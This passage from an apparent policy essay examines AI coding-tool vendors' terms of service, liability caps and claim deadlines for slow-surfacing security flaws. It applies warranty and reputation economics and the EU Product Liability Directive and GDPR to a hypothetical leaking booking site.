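SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the product had been renamed. The change of owner can explain parts of Cursor's terms, but the rename cannot, because both sets of terms are older than the new name. The business agreement lists SpaceXAI, an affiliate, among the companies that its liability limits protect. The deadlines and the choice of Texas courts also closely match those in the consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which covers SpaceX's other AI products, so they may well have come from the new owner.

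If SpaceX moved Grok Build onto those general terms, the cap for an individual subscriber would be the greater of $100 and everything the subscriber has paid, with no six-month window. After thirty months at $20 a month, that would be $600 instead of $120. But the subscriber would owe an indemnity for any claim related to using the service or its output, which is much broader than Cursor's indemnity.

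The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) caps liability at 12 months' fees. It promises that the service will perform materially as documented, but excludes problems resulting from output. A customer could therefore complain that the tool failed to run, but probably not that it ran well and wrote an insecure page.

### Do other vendors promise more?

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents covering nine coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed the unclear ones until they agreed. All nine vendors gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. The wording varied, as these six examples show.

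| Tool | Position on the output, from Treude |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and API) | User must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate |
| GitHub Copilot | User is fully responsible for suggestions, including any breach of law or of other people's rights |
| Google (Gemini) | Google's standard service disclaimers apply |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Use is entirely at the user's own risk |
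| Replit | Replit accepts no responsibility for accuracy, and the user covers its losses from their use |
| JetBrains AI | User covers claims against JetBrains over inputs and outputs |

Treude studied published terms, so the comparison leaves out any better terms that large customers negotiated privately (a later section covers negotiated warranties). Some of the documents were also old, including one from April 2023 for an Amazon tool. Still, nine vendors that compete hard on speed and price all took the same position on correctness.

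An Anthropic customer's position depends heavily on which plan it buys. The consumer terms apply to Claude Code when somebody uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan, according to Anthropic's guide to its policies. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) exclude all damages, including direct damages, and cap any liability that the law won't let the company exclude at the greater of six months' fees and $100. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims about any product or service the user makes with the tool, such as a booking site. If a customer of the walking-holiday firm was burgled after the leak and sued Anthropic, the firm would have agreed to cover Anthropic's losses, with no cap on the amount.

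Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are more lenient. They cap liability at 12 months' fees, and the customer has to indemnify Anthropic only against claims about data the customer supplied or uses that break Anthropic's rules.

| Terms | Most the vendor pays for faulty code | Deadline for contract and negligence claims | Cover for copyright claims over the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, individual | Six months' fees or $100 | 2 years | No |
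| Cursor, business | 12 months' fees | 2 years | Yes |
| SpaceXSI, consumer | All fees paid or $100 | 2 years and a day | No |
| SpaceXSI, business | 12 months' fees | 2 years and a day | Yes |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100 | None in the dispute clauses | No |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | None in the dispute clauses | Yes |

Where the table gives two amounts, the larger applies. All the copyright promises have exceptions, and some of the business caps do not apply to gross negligence.

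The business versions are better for the customer in nearly every row, but a six-person firm is likely to buy the $20 individual plan. So the customers least able to check the code tend to get the weakest terms.

### Does the clock start with the code or with the leak?

If the office manager used Cursor under its individual terms, at $20 a month, the cap depends on what counts as the "event". If it is the leak, the cap is $120, the amount she had paid in the six months before it. If it is the writing of the page, the $100 minimum applies, because she had only just subscribed.

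The deadline depends on the same question. A state-law claim must start within two years of "the event or facts giving rise to a dispute," and Anysphere doesn't define the event. If the event is writing the page, the firm lost its claim after 24 months, half a year before anyone knew that the site leaked. If the event is the leak, the firm has another two years.

Anysphere's lawyers could argue that the vendor's only failure was to produce a faulty page, and that this happened in the first few weekends. American sales law partly supports them, because the time limit for a claim over faulty goods normally runs from delivery, whether or not the buyer knows about the fault. The firm's lawyers could reply that there was nothing to dispute until a stranger read the bookings. A negligence claim normally requires actual harm, and courts tend to read unclear wording against the company that wrote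 it. The firm's lawyers might also argue that the assistant repeated the mistake each time it edited the page without adding the missing check, so the last edit should count as the date of the failure. It is hard to predict who would win.

SpaceXSI has closed off one way out for its business customers. Courts sometimes start the clock only when the injured party could have discovered the problem. Under SpaceXSI's terms, the clock starts on the earlier of two dates: the date of the event, and the date when the customer knew or should have known of it. Nobody can know of an event before it happens, so the date of the event always decides, and late discovery never gives the customer more time. That still doesn't settle whether the event is the writing or the leak. (The period of two years and a day may reflect a Texas law that voids most contractual deadlines shorter than two years.)

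If the deadline runs from when the code is written, the exponential curve for older open-source flaws gives a rough estimate of how many would surface too late. With a four-year mean lifetime and a two-year deadline, the share still hidden when the deadline passes is e^(−2/4), or about 61%. The table repeats the calculation for the other lifetimes given earlier. It also includes a four-year deadline because California law governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, and California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract.

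| Mean lifetime | Still hidden after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (if AI finds flaws six times as fast) | 22% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 511 days (JavaScript projects) | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 years (C and C++ projects) | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 87% | 75% | 56% |

The result depends heavily on how fast people find flaws. If that takes four years on average, the deadline to sue in state court passes before most flaws are found. If AI tools do cut the average to eight months, the deadline hardly matters. The JavaScript row is probably the best guide for the booking site.

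Cursor's terms also require 45 days of informal negotiation before anyone can sue, and they don't extend the deadline for suing to make up for it. In practice, a customer has to find a flaw at least 45 days before that deadline.

The deadline matters little to most small customers, because the cap has already made their claims worthless. It matters more to a company with a large cap, or to one that can get past the cap by proving gross negligence. Such a company could lose a claim worth millions of dollars because the flaw took too long to appear.

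### Why is copyright different?

Vendors are much more generous about intellectual property claims. An AI model can reproduce code that belongs to somebody else, and the owner may then sue the firm that used it. Under Cursor's business agreement, Anysphere will defend the customer and pay its losses, with no liability cap, if someone claims that a suggestion infringes their intellectual property. Anthropic makes a similar uncapped promise to business customers, which also covers claims about its training data. Treude found that OpenAI offers enterprise customers an indemnity for output too.

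So under business terms, a vendor would pay the whole judgment if a rival proved that the booking page copied its code, but at most a year's fees if the page exposed every customer's home address.

These promises are evidence that a vendor can sensibly stand behind code whose faults may appear years later, so the delay alone doesn't seem to explain the disclaimers. A copied passage is also a latent defect, because it passes every test and its owner may take years to notice it. As with other defects, the vendor can't see where the customer uses the code.

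Other differences probably matter more. Copying starts with the vendor's own training data and model, so the vendor has less room to blame the customer, and it can filter out long matches with known code. The vendor would also have to defend its training methods in court whether the copyright owner sued it or its customer, so it may prefer to control the case. Security flaws are also common, so a vendor that promised to pay for them would expect to pay often, whereas it may hope that copyright claims against its customers stay rare.

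A company's lawyers also know about the copyright risk before they sign, because they have read about the lawsuits, and they can refuse to approve a tool without protection. Vendors probably offered these indemnities partly to win such customers. If so, the market disciplined vendors over a hidden defect because large buyers were worried about it in advance.

Exceptions narrow these promises. Anthropic's promise does not cover claims that arise from the customer changing the output or combining it with other technology, and programmers do both to nearly all the code they use. Anysphere has similar exceptions. OpenAI does not protect customers who turned off or ignored its filtering and safety features. A vendor could attach a similar condition to a promise about security, covering access-control flaws only for customers who had run its security scan and fixed what it found.

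### Who can check the code more cheaply?

The vendors have a reasonable defence of their terms. A vendor doesn't know whether its code will run a school project or a payroll, what the customer changed afterwards, or which records the customer meant to publish. Lovable made that last point when it disputed its entry in the vulnerability database. The customer can often check more easily than the vendor, as the office manager could have done with a second account.

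George Priest's *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981) argued that sellers cover the losses they can prevent or insure more cheaply than buyers can, and exclude the rest. On this view, a disclaimer may save both sides money. SpaceXSI tells its business customers that the price reflects the division of risk, and a $20 subscription could hardly stay at $20 if it included insurance against data breaches.

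This argument is good for a bank that has security staff and chooses to deploy the code, but much weaker for the office manager, who didn't know this kind of flaw existed. The vendor knows that access checks go missing, and it could build a review once and spread the cost over all its customers. It could also ask customers which records they want to publish, since it can't tell on its own.

Vendors are also selling products that make the code harder to check. 凤凰网 reports that the rewritten Grok Build can run dozens or hundreds of agents in parallel. No customer can read the work of a hundred agents line by line, and at the software firm with 802 developers, the share of changes that any human reviewed was already falling. Yet Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating all of the output. Treude argues that the contracts treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, no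 matter how much the agent did by itself. That made sense when a tool suggested a line and a programmer accepted it, but it becomes harder to justify as agents plan and carry out larger changes.

Few users know that they have accepted these obligations. Treude notes that they rarely appear in the product itself, and that a developer may see them only once, in a long legal document, when opening an account.

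### What a warranty would tell buyers

A warranty pays the buyer when something goes wrong, but it can also help the buyer choose. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), the economist Sanford Grossman showed that this works because a promise to pay for failures costs a seller more when its product fails often. If warranties are cheap to write and enforce, sellers of good products will offer them, and buyers will assume that a seller who refuses has a bad product.

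Suppose a careful vendor's tool leaves a costly flaw in 1% of the sites it builds, and a careless vendor's tool does so in 10%. Buyers can't tell the two apart. The careful vendor promises $2,000 to any customer who finds such a flaw. This costs it an average of $20 per customer, while the same promise would cost the careless vendor $200. If customers will pay $100 more in total for a tool that comes with the promise, the careful vendor gains $80 per customer by offering it, while the careless vendor would lose $100. Only the careful vendor makes the promise, so buyers can identify the better tool without inspecting the code.

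If the promise expires two years after the tool wrote the code, only 39% of the flaws on the four-year curve surface in time. The promise then costs the careful vendor about $8 per customer and the careless one about $79, so the careless vendor makes $21 by offering it too. Since both tools carry the same promise, buyers can't use it to tell them apart. A payment above about $2,550 would make the promise too expensive for the careless vendor again. Buyers therefore learn very little from a short warranty on a defect that surfaces slowly, unless the payment is large.

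None of the vendors compared above makes such a promise in its standard terms about the security of the code its tool writes. Because they all disclaim it, a buyer can't use the disclaimers to tell the vendors apart. Grossman's argument suggests that a vendor with a safer tool should have made such a promise by now, so something must be preventing it.

Customers might take less care if the vendor paid for everything. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross examined this problem in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985). When a product's reliability depends on both the seller's effort and the buyer's, a full warranty gives the buyer less reason to be careful, while the lack of any warranty gives the seller less reason to make the product reliable. Their analysis favours a partial warranty, so that both bear some of the loss if the product fails. That seems right for coding tools, and it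 supports a limited promise about security rather than none.

Another is that the vendor, unlike Grossman's seller, may not know its own failure rate. A model may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects, so the claims could all arrive together.

Even so, Lovable might be able to afford the payments. Crissy Field found 7,403 Lovable projects sending out email addresses. Paying $2,000 for each would have cost $14.8 million, about 3% of the annual recurring revenue that Lovable claimed in June 2026. Some of those projects would not have qualified for payment, but Lovable would also have to pay for flaws in projects that Crissy Field did not examine.

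Without warranties, buyers could still learn from each other's measurements, but some vendors restrict sharing them. Cursor's users may share benchmark results only if they include everything needed to repeat the tests. This is fair for a published study, but it would discourage a company from sharing a rough comparison that used its private code. SpaceXSI goes further with its business customers by classing "performance information relating to the Services" as its own confidential information. A company that counted the security flaws in its AI-written code for three years might have the evidence other buyers need, but it would have to ask a lawyer before sharing it.

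## Does delay by itself remove the incentive to sell good tools?

Because tool vendors promise almost nothing about the security of the code, a dissatisfied buyer's main recourse is to take its business elsewhere. That threat weakens when flaws take years to come to light, but a late penalty can still deter careless work if it is large and likely enough. On the illustrative numbers below, a four-year delay does not make careless work profitable by itself, but it does when combined with a low chance that anyone traces the flaw to the tool.

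### Dropping bad tools and fearing discovery

Lost sales can improve a market through selection or deterrence. Selection happens when buyers drop the products that disappoint them and keep the rest. Good sellers then grow and bad ones shrink, even if no seller plans ahead. Deterrence happens when a seller maintains quality because it expects buyers to find out if it doesn't. If deterrence works well, buyers may never have to drop a seller. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes a similar distinction between expecting a seller to do something and believing it to be something.

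Markets can favour better firms even when buyers have poor evidence of quality. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models markets where buyers can judge a product only imperfectly, even after using it. Better firms in the model still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. But the evidence has to reach buyers while they are still choosing.

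In the warranty example, one vendor's tool leaves a costly flaw in 1% of the sites it builds, and the other's does so in 10%. If every flaw showed at once, the vendors would upset 1% and 10% of their customers, a gap of nine percentage points. On the four-year curve for older software, only 22% of the flaws surface in the first year, so the shares that year are 0.2% and 2.2%. That two-point gap is easy to miss among all the customers who leave over price or speed. By the time the gap gets close to nine points, both vendors will be selling different models from the ones that built those sites.

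Deterrence can work even if buyers learn about defects only after their next purchase. A vendor deciding this year whether to pay for better security checks can take account of customers it might lose in four years. Delay reduces the present value of that loss but doesn't eliminate it. Selection breaks down at shorter delays than deterrence does, because it depends on buyers knowing about defects when they choose a tool.

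### Why would a seller stay honest without a contract?

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) gives the standard account of deterrence. It assumes that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In each period, a seller can deliver the quality it promised or something cheaper that looks the same at the time of sale. If it cheats, every buyer knows by the next period and none comes back.

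Even this perfect communication among buyers does not deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because the seller then makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. The price has to stay far enough above cost that the lost future profits outweigh the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler describe this premium as "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment.

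Extra profit attracts new firms, which can't compete by cutting prices because buyers would stop trusting them. Firms instead spend on things, such as advertising, that would lose their value if customers left. This spending works like collateral. A trained AI model is plausibly collateral too, because the developer can't recover the training cost if customers leave. A tool vendor that rents its model from another company has less to lose.

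Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out the prices that would stop sellers from cutting quality for a quick gain "before buyers catch on." An earlier version of the analysis, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, shows what a longer delay does to them. If buyers discover quality n years after the sale, the premium over cost is

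premium = ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) × (cost of the good product − cost of the poor one)

where r is the yearly interest rate. Suppose a careful coding tool costs $200 a year to supply, a careless one costs $120, and r is 10%. With a one-year delay the premium is $8, so the careful tool sells for $208. With a four-year delay the premium is $37 and the price is $237.

Shapiro also allowed for quality that buyers may fail to notice. With a one-year delay, the premium becomes the cost difference times r, divided by the chance that buyers notice in any one year. If that chance is 30%, the premium needed for the careful tool rises from $8 to $27.

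In this model, delay makes trustworthy tools more expensive but doesn't eliminate them. Some buyers who would have paid $208 won't pay $237, so they buy a worse tool or none. Shapiro (1982) similarly concluded in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a lag.

The premium also works only if buyers know roughly what a good product costs and distrust anything cheaper. Klein and Leffler think crude rules learned from experience, such as trusting heavily advertised brands, can be enough. The office manager had never bought a coding tool, so she had no experience on which to base such rules.

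### When does skimping pay?

A simpler model separates the effect of delay from the effect of poor tracing. Suppose a vendor could run a security review on every project by default, and skimps by leaving it out. The model needs five quantities:

- s is the amount the vendor saves each year by skimping.
- T is the number of years before the resulting flaws come to light.
- q is the probability that buyers then blame the tool.
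- V is the value, at that moment, of the future profits the vendor loses if they do.
- d is the yearly discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar due in a year. If d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents.

The prospect of exposure deters the vendor if

q·d^T·V > s(1 − d^T)/(1 − d)

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the sum of T years of savings (s + sd + sd² and so on), both in today's money.

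The table uses s = 1, V = 10 and d = 0.9, which are only illustrative. At this discount factor, V = 10 is the value of a profit of 1 a year forever, so the vendor would double its profit by skimping.

| Years until exposure | Savings | Loss if exposure is certain | Expected loss if the chance is 30% | Chance of exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 11% |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 30% |
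| 4 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 | Even certainty is not enough |

If exposure is certain, skimping is unprofitable when the delay is one year (a cost of 9.0 against a gain of 1.0) or four years (6.6 against 3.4). It becomes profitable only when the delay exceeds about six and a half years. If the chance of exposure is 30%, skimping is still unprofitable at one year (an expected cost of 2.7 against a gain of 1.0) but profitable at four (2.0 against 3.4). The break-even delay at that chance is very close to thirty months, which happens to be how long the booking site's flaw stayed hidden.

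So a delay of a few years doesn't remove the incentive to sell good tools when the vendor is sure to be blamed for defects. But tracing is often poor. In the case of OpenClaw, the Georgia Tech team could tie only about 20 of more than 300 flaws to an AI tool. If the vendor's chance of exposure were also that low, about 7%, skimping on quality would pay even with a one-year delay.

However, a vendor has many customers, and a few traced flaws may be enough to damage its reputation. Suppose its tool has left one flaw in each of 1,000 sites. On the four-year curve, about 120 of those flaws surface within six months. If somebody traces even a handful of them to the tool, the vendor is exposed years before the typical customer learns of a problem, and its q is much higher than the chance of tracing any single flaw. Klein and Leffler noted that franchise chains benefit from the same effect, because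 customers pool what they learn at many outlets. This seems the best reason to think that deterrence can survive long delays.

Someone has to do the pooling, though. Outside researchers did it for Lovable's public apps, but the owners of 120 private sites built with a general coding assistant have no particular reason to tell each other about defects, and some would prefer to keep the leak secret.

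The model also simplifies the timing of exposure. If exposure comes at a random moment, four years away on average, the possibility of early discovery raises the expected loss. With a 30% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2.1 against a gain of 3.0, so skimping is still profitable, but less so. A bigger simplification is the assumption that the vendor knows how many flaws a default review would prevent, since it may never have measured this.

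### What the vendor stands to lose

The most doubtful assumption is that exposure costs the vendor all of its future profits, V. CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue after its outage. If exposure costs a vendor only a tenth of V, skimping pays even when discovery is certain and takes one year, because the vendor gains 1.0 and loses 0.9. Coding tools are easier to replace than CrowdStrike's product, so a tenth may be too low. But the share of customers who leave matters at least as much as the delay.

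Buyers also respond mainly to harm they bear themselves. The walking-holiday firm has little reason to cancel its subscription because a customer was burgled, so V can be small when the harm falls on outsiders, even if buyers learn of it quickly.

A vendor that may go out of business has little reason to protect profits it may never earn. If it has a 15% chance of failing each year, its effective discount factor d falls from 0.9 to 0.765 (0.9 × 0.85), and the value of its future profits falls from 10 to 4.3. With a four-year delay and certain exposure, the expected loss from skimping is 1.5, less than the 2.8 it saves, so the vendor skimps. A firm racing for market share may reason the same way if its managers believe that only the leaders will survive the next few years.

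Growth can also have the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm expecting to grow has more future business to lose, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. If V is 20 instead of 10, the result reverses in the case with a four-year delay and a 30% chance of exposure, because the expected loss of 3.9 now exceeds the savings of 3.4. A well-funded market leader may therefore have good reason to be careful even when a struggling challenger selling a similar tool has very little.

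#### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that may be insolvent when the claims arrive has a further reason to take too little care. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and reduces the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 4%. It prevents $6,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a firm with $30,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 6% of $30,000, or $1,800, and the firm won't spend $2,500 on it.

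That calculation assumes the firm is liable for any loss it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder when the law holds a firm liable only for carelessness. Taking the precaution then frees the firm from liability altogether. This saves it 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so paying $2,500 makes sense. A firm with very few assets will take no care under either rule.

Delay makes the problem worse, because a start-up that is solvent when it sells the tool may have nothing left four years later. It can also attract firms that should stay out of the market. Shavell showed that parties who can't pay for the damage they might do take up risky activities too often and too carelessly. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance. The firm with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of its premium covering losses it could never have paid anyway.

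A liability cap has a similar effect on a firm with plenty of money. If a vendor's terms limit a customer's claim to $100 and the courts enforce them, the vendor has the same incentive with respect to that claim as a firm with only $100 in assets. Reputational losses are capped too, since a vendor can't lose more than its whole business, however much harm its code does.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have wrongly treated firms that can't pay and firms that nobody catches as the same problem. The distinction is useful here because the remedies differ. Better records of which tool wrote which code would raise q, but they would not give a firm the money to pay for the harm it caused.

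### Does the verdict fall on the wrong version?

Vendors replace their models within months, so the model that wrote the booking site will probably have been replaced long before the site leaks data. Choosing between versions therefore does almost nothing to reduce flaws that take a long time to cause harm.

One reply is that customers buy from a company, which is still there after a model version is replaced. Klein and Leffler's model supports this. If everyone knows when a seller will make its last sale, no price premium can keep it honest. The seller has no reason to deliver good quality in the final period, so buyers won't pay for it then. The same reasoning then removes the incentive in the period before, and so on back to the first. A model version is in roughly that position, because everyone expects it to be replaced. A company usually has no known closing date, and an uncertain end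 can be enough to sustain the incentive.

The brand argument is therefore sound only if buyers hold an old version's faults against the new one, which isn't always sensible. If a vendor's latest model is much better at access checks, a customer who rejects it because of a page an older version wrote thirty months ago is hurting itself. The faster models improve, the more reason buyers have to forgive old flaws, and the less a vendor has to fear from flaws in the code its model writes today.

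Buyers can still learn about a vendor's current tool from old faults if those faults have a lasting cause, such as the company's training methods or its unwillingness to slow the tool down with extra checks. To find out whether they do, a buyer would need flaw rates for several successive versions from each vendor. It would have to wait years for the rates on recent versions, because many flaws in young code have not yet been found (right-censoring).

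A brand can cover several products as well as several versions. Klein and Leffler suggest that if customers react to one bad product by buying less of everything the firm sells, the firm risks its whole reputation on each product. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, finds that this works only for a firm with a monopoly on at least one product. In a competitive market, the profit on each product is just enough to deter the firm from cheating on that product, and a firm that cheats on all its products at once also gains on all of them. On this view, a company that dominates another software market can use that position to make its coding tool more credible, but a start-up that sells two AI products against strong rivals can't use one to make the other more credible.

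Companies can also drop a brand. Cabral shows that trust collapses if a seller can cheat and then cheaply start again under a new name. Such a seller loses only the cost of building that name, so this cost replaces V. With s = 1, d = 0.9 and certain exposure, a new name must cost more than 1.1 to deter cheating when the delay is one year, and more than 5.2 when it is four. Building a well-known coding tool is expensive, which discourages this. A new name also doesn't hide a seller's past if buyers know about the change, as they can with Cursor's change to Grok Build.

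### Can slower information ever help?

In the models so far, delay weakens the incentive to be honest. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) describes an exception among partners who deal with each other repeatedly. If the partners can see each other's actions perfectly, a shorter wait for information makes cooperation easier in the same way a lower interest rate does. If they see only imperfect evidence, a lower interest rate still helps, but a shorter wait makes cooperation harder when the rate is already low.

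Penalties that deter skimping also fall on careful vendors who have bad luck. Suppose a careful vendor has a 10% chance of a bad quarter, a skimping vendor always has one, and skimping saves 1 per quarter. If customers judge each quarter separately, skimping raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 100%, so a penalty of about 1.1 cancels the gain. But the careful vendor also pays that penalty in one quarter out of ten on average, which costs it 0.11 a quarter, or 0.44 a year.

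Now suppose customers see results only every six months and impose a penalty only if both quarters were bad. A careful vendor has a 1% chance of two bad quarters. Skimping in one quarter raises the chance to 10%, so the penalty has to be about 11 to deter it. The careful vendor now loses an average of 0.11 every half-year, or 0.22 a year, half as much as before. This works only if the vendor doesn't learn the first quarter's result early, because after a good quarter it could skimp in the next one without risk.

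A penalty of 11 works only on a vendor with that much future business to lose, so the result requires a low interest rate and gives little reassurance about a struggling start-up. *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* (Dellarocas, 2006) reports a similar result for online marketplaces such as eBay. When ratings are noisy and honest sellers earn a high enough margin, a site can get more honest dealing by publishing a summary of ratings after a set number of sales than by posting each rating immediately.

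Latent defects mostly involve a different kind of delay from the one in these models, where evidence builds up and reliably reaches customers later. Evidence of a hidden flaw may never reach them, or it may arrive with no indication of which tool caused the flaw. Waiting longer doesn't make such evidence more accurate, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime.

The result is more relevant to trackers such as Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar. The Radar's monthly counts are small, so a vendor could lose customers over one unlucky month. A tracker could warn the owner of the affected software as soon as it finds a flaw, and publish its comparison of vendors only once or twice a year.

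## Can liability law return the cost to those who made the software?

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers never noticed or chose to forgive. If a vendor expected to owe damages when its code leaked people's data, skimping on security would put more than its sales at risk, and some of the money would reach the people harmed. New European rules partly do this, but they don't cover most of the harm that a data leak does, and the claims they allow are mainly against the firm that deploys the software. American law offers less to people harmed by bad code.

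### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. Each member state has to write it into national law. Under both directives, the manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable care. It was never clear whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new one covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or on the seller's servers.

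The directive applies to products that go on the market or into first use after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so nearly all the AI-written software now running is outside the new law unless somebody substantially modifies it. Suppose the walking-holiday firm is in the EU, opens its booking site in January 2027 and loses its customers' data thirty months later, in July 2029.

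Several of the directive's articles remove obstacles to a claim that vendors' terms create. Article 15 bars contracts from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect. Article 16 gives an injured person three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the firm's customers learned all of this in August 2029, they would have until August 2032. By contrast, Cursor's terms could have ended the firm's own claim against the vendor in January 2029, six months before the leak.

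Under Article 17, claims end ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear, such as a cancer that developed after faulty software in a hospital machine gave a patient too much radiation. On the curve for older open-source flaws, which has a four-year mean, only 8% are still hidden after ten years. With a seven-year mean, like OpenSSL's, 24% would surface after the ten-year limit.

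Software is updated frequently, but only a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, according to the recitals, the explanatory notes that open the European Union's directive. If an ordinary update introduces a flaw in the tenth year, the people it harms seem to have a year or less to sue.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after they released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software they still control, and they keep control for as long as they can send updates. They can therefore be liable for failing to supply a security update. According to the recitals, this does not create a duty to supply updates, but the law firm Freshfields thinks it might in practice. A victim's carelessness, such as ignoring an update, can reduce the manufacturer's liability, but an attacker's part in the harm does not.

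A claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which is hard for someone who has never seen the code. Once a claim looks plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules could help a claimant trace a flaw to a coding tool, but only if the firm kept records of what the tool wrote, which the directive doesn't require.

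### Why most of the leak is outside the directive

Article 6 covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. The stranger who copied the booking site's records did not destroy or corrupt any data. The recitals leave data leaks to data-protection law and also exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage to property. The walking-holiday firm can't claim at all, because the directive gives rights only to natural persons (human beings).

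A burglary is harder to classify. If a burglar used the leaked holiday dates to break into a customer's home, the broken door would be damaged property. But the customer would have to convince a court that the leak led to the burglary, and that the site is a product, although the firm sells holidays, not software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests that a company that develops software for its own use can be liable as its manufacturer. It relies on an older case about a defective fluid that one public hospital made and another used in treatment. But it warns that the EU's Court of Justice has not decided whether this reasoning still applies when software and service are closely interwoven.

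The customers would do better to claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the directive leaves intact. It entitles people to compensation for financial loss and distress when an organisation mishandles their data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that fear of misuse after a leak can count as damage, but claimants must prove they suffered it, because a breach of the rules is not enough by itself. The organisation must show that its security was adequate, which would be difficult for a firm whose site never checked who was looking at a booking.

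| Loss from the booking site | Product Liability Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's worry about the leak | No, unless it becomes a recognised illness | Possibly |
| Customer's money lost to fraud | No | Yes, if the leak caused it |
| Customer's broken door | Possibly | Possibly |
| Firm's repairs and lost bookings | No | No |
| Bank's refunds to fraud victims | No | Probably not |

People can bring GDPR claims against the organisation that decides how to use their data, here the walking-holiday firm, or against one that processes the data on its behalf. A vendor that also hosts its customers' apps may be a processor with its own security duties, but one that only supplied the coding assistant probably fits neither description. If 2,000 of the firm's customers each won €100, the firm would owe €200,000 for a site built with a $20 subscription, and the vendor's terms would let it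 recover no more than about $100.

The GDPR still helps market discipline indirectly by making the deploying firm bear more of the harm. A bank with lawyers can then put pressure on toolmakers through its choice of tools. The office manager can do so only if she knows about the risk before the leak and can tell which tool is safer.

### Is a coding tool part of what it builds?

A customer might prefer to sue the tool vendor, which has more money than a six-person firm. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and Freshfields notes that the claimant can sue either directly. An AI model that runs inside a product is plausibly a component. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone because of its AI component. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic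 could then be liable along with the carmaker.

But the coding assistant wrote the booking site and does not run inside it, much as a lathe shapes a part without becoming part of the car. Only the code remains in the site, and the recitals class "mere source code" as information, which is not a product.

That exclusion may not protect the vendor. KI Codex, a blog, summarises a 2024 article by Raphael Brenner in a German law journal. Brenner argues that a developer who hands source code to a manufacturer can be liable for a defective component once the manufacturer turns the code into working software. A court would have to decide whether a company whose AI model wrote the code counts as such a developer.

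A claimant could instead argue that the coding tool is itself the defective product. The European Law Institute proposes separating products from services by asking who chose the software, who decided when to run it, who gave it instructions and who checked the result. With a coding assistant, the customer mostly does each of these things, so under this test the assistant is a product that the vendor supplied. The institute mentions a similar case in a footnote, in which an AI tool writes a device's built-in software and that software damages the device.

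The vendor could argue that a tool that sometimes writes faulty code may still be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. It could also point out that the office manager decided to publish the site, though national courts differ on how far a human decision breaks the chain of causation. A component maker can escape liability if the defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions, and the manager wrote the instructions. A warning that users bear all risks would not be enough to protect the vendor, because under the recitals a warning can't make a defective product safe.

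No court has ruled on this, and a court could decide either way. Even if the vendor lost, it could try to recover the money from the walking-holiday firm under an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, because Article 15 protects only the injured person. National rules on unfair contracts might prevent this. If they didn't, the vendor would bear the loss only when the firm could not pay.

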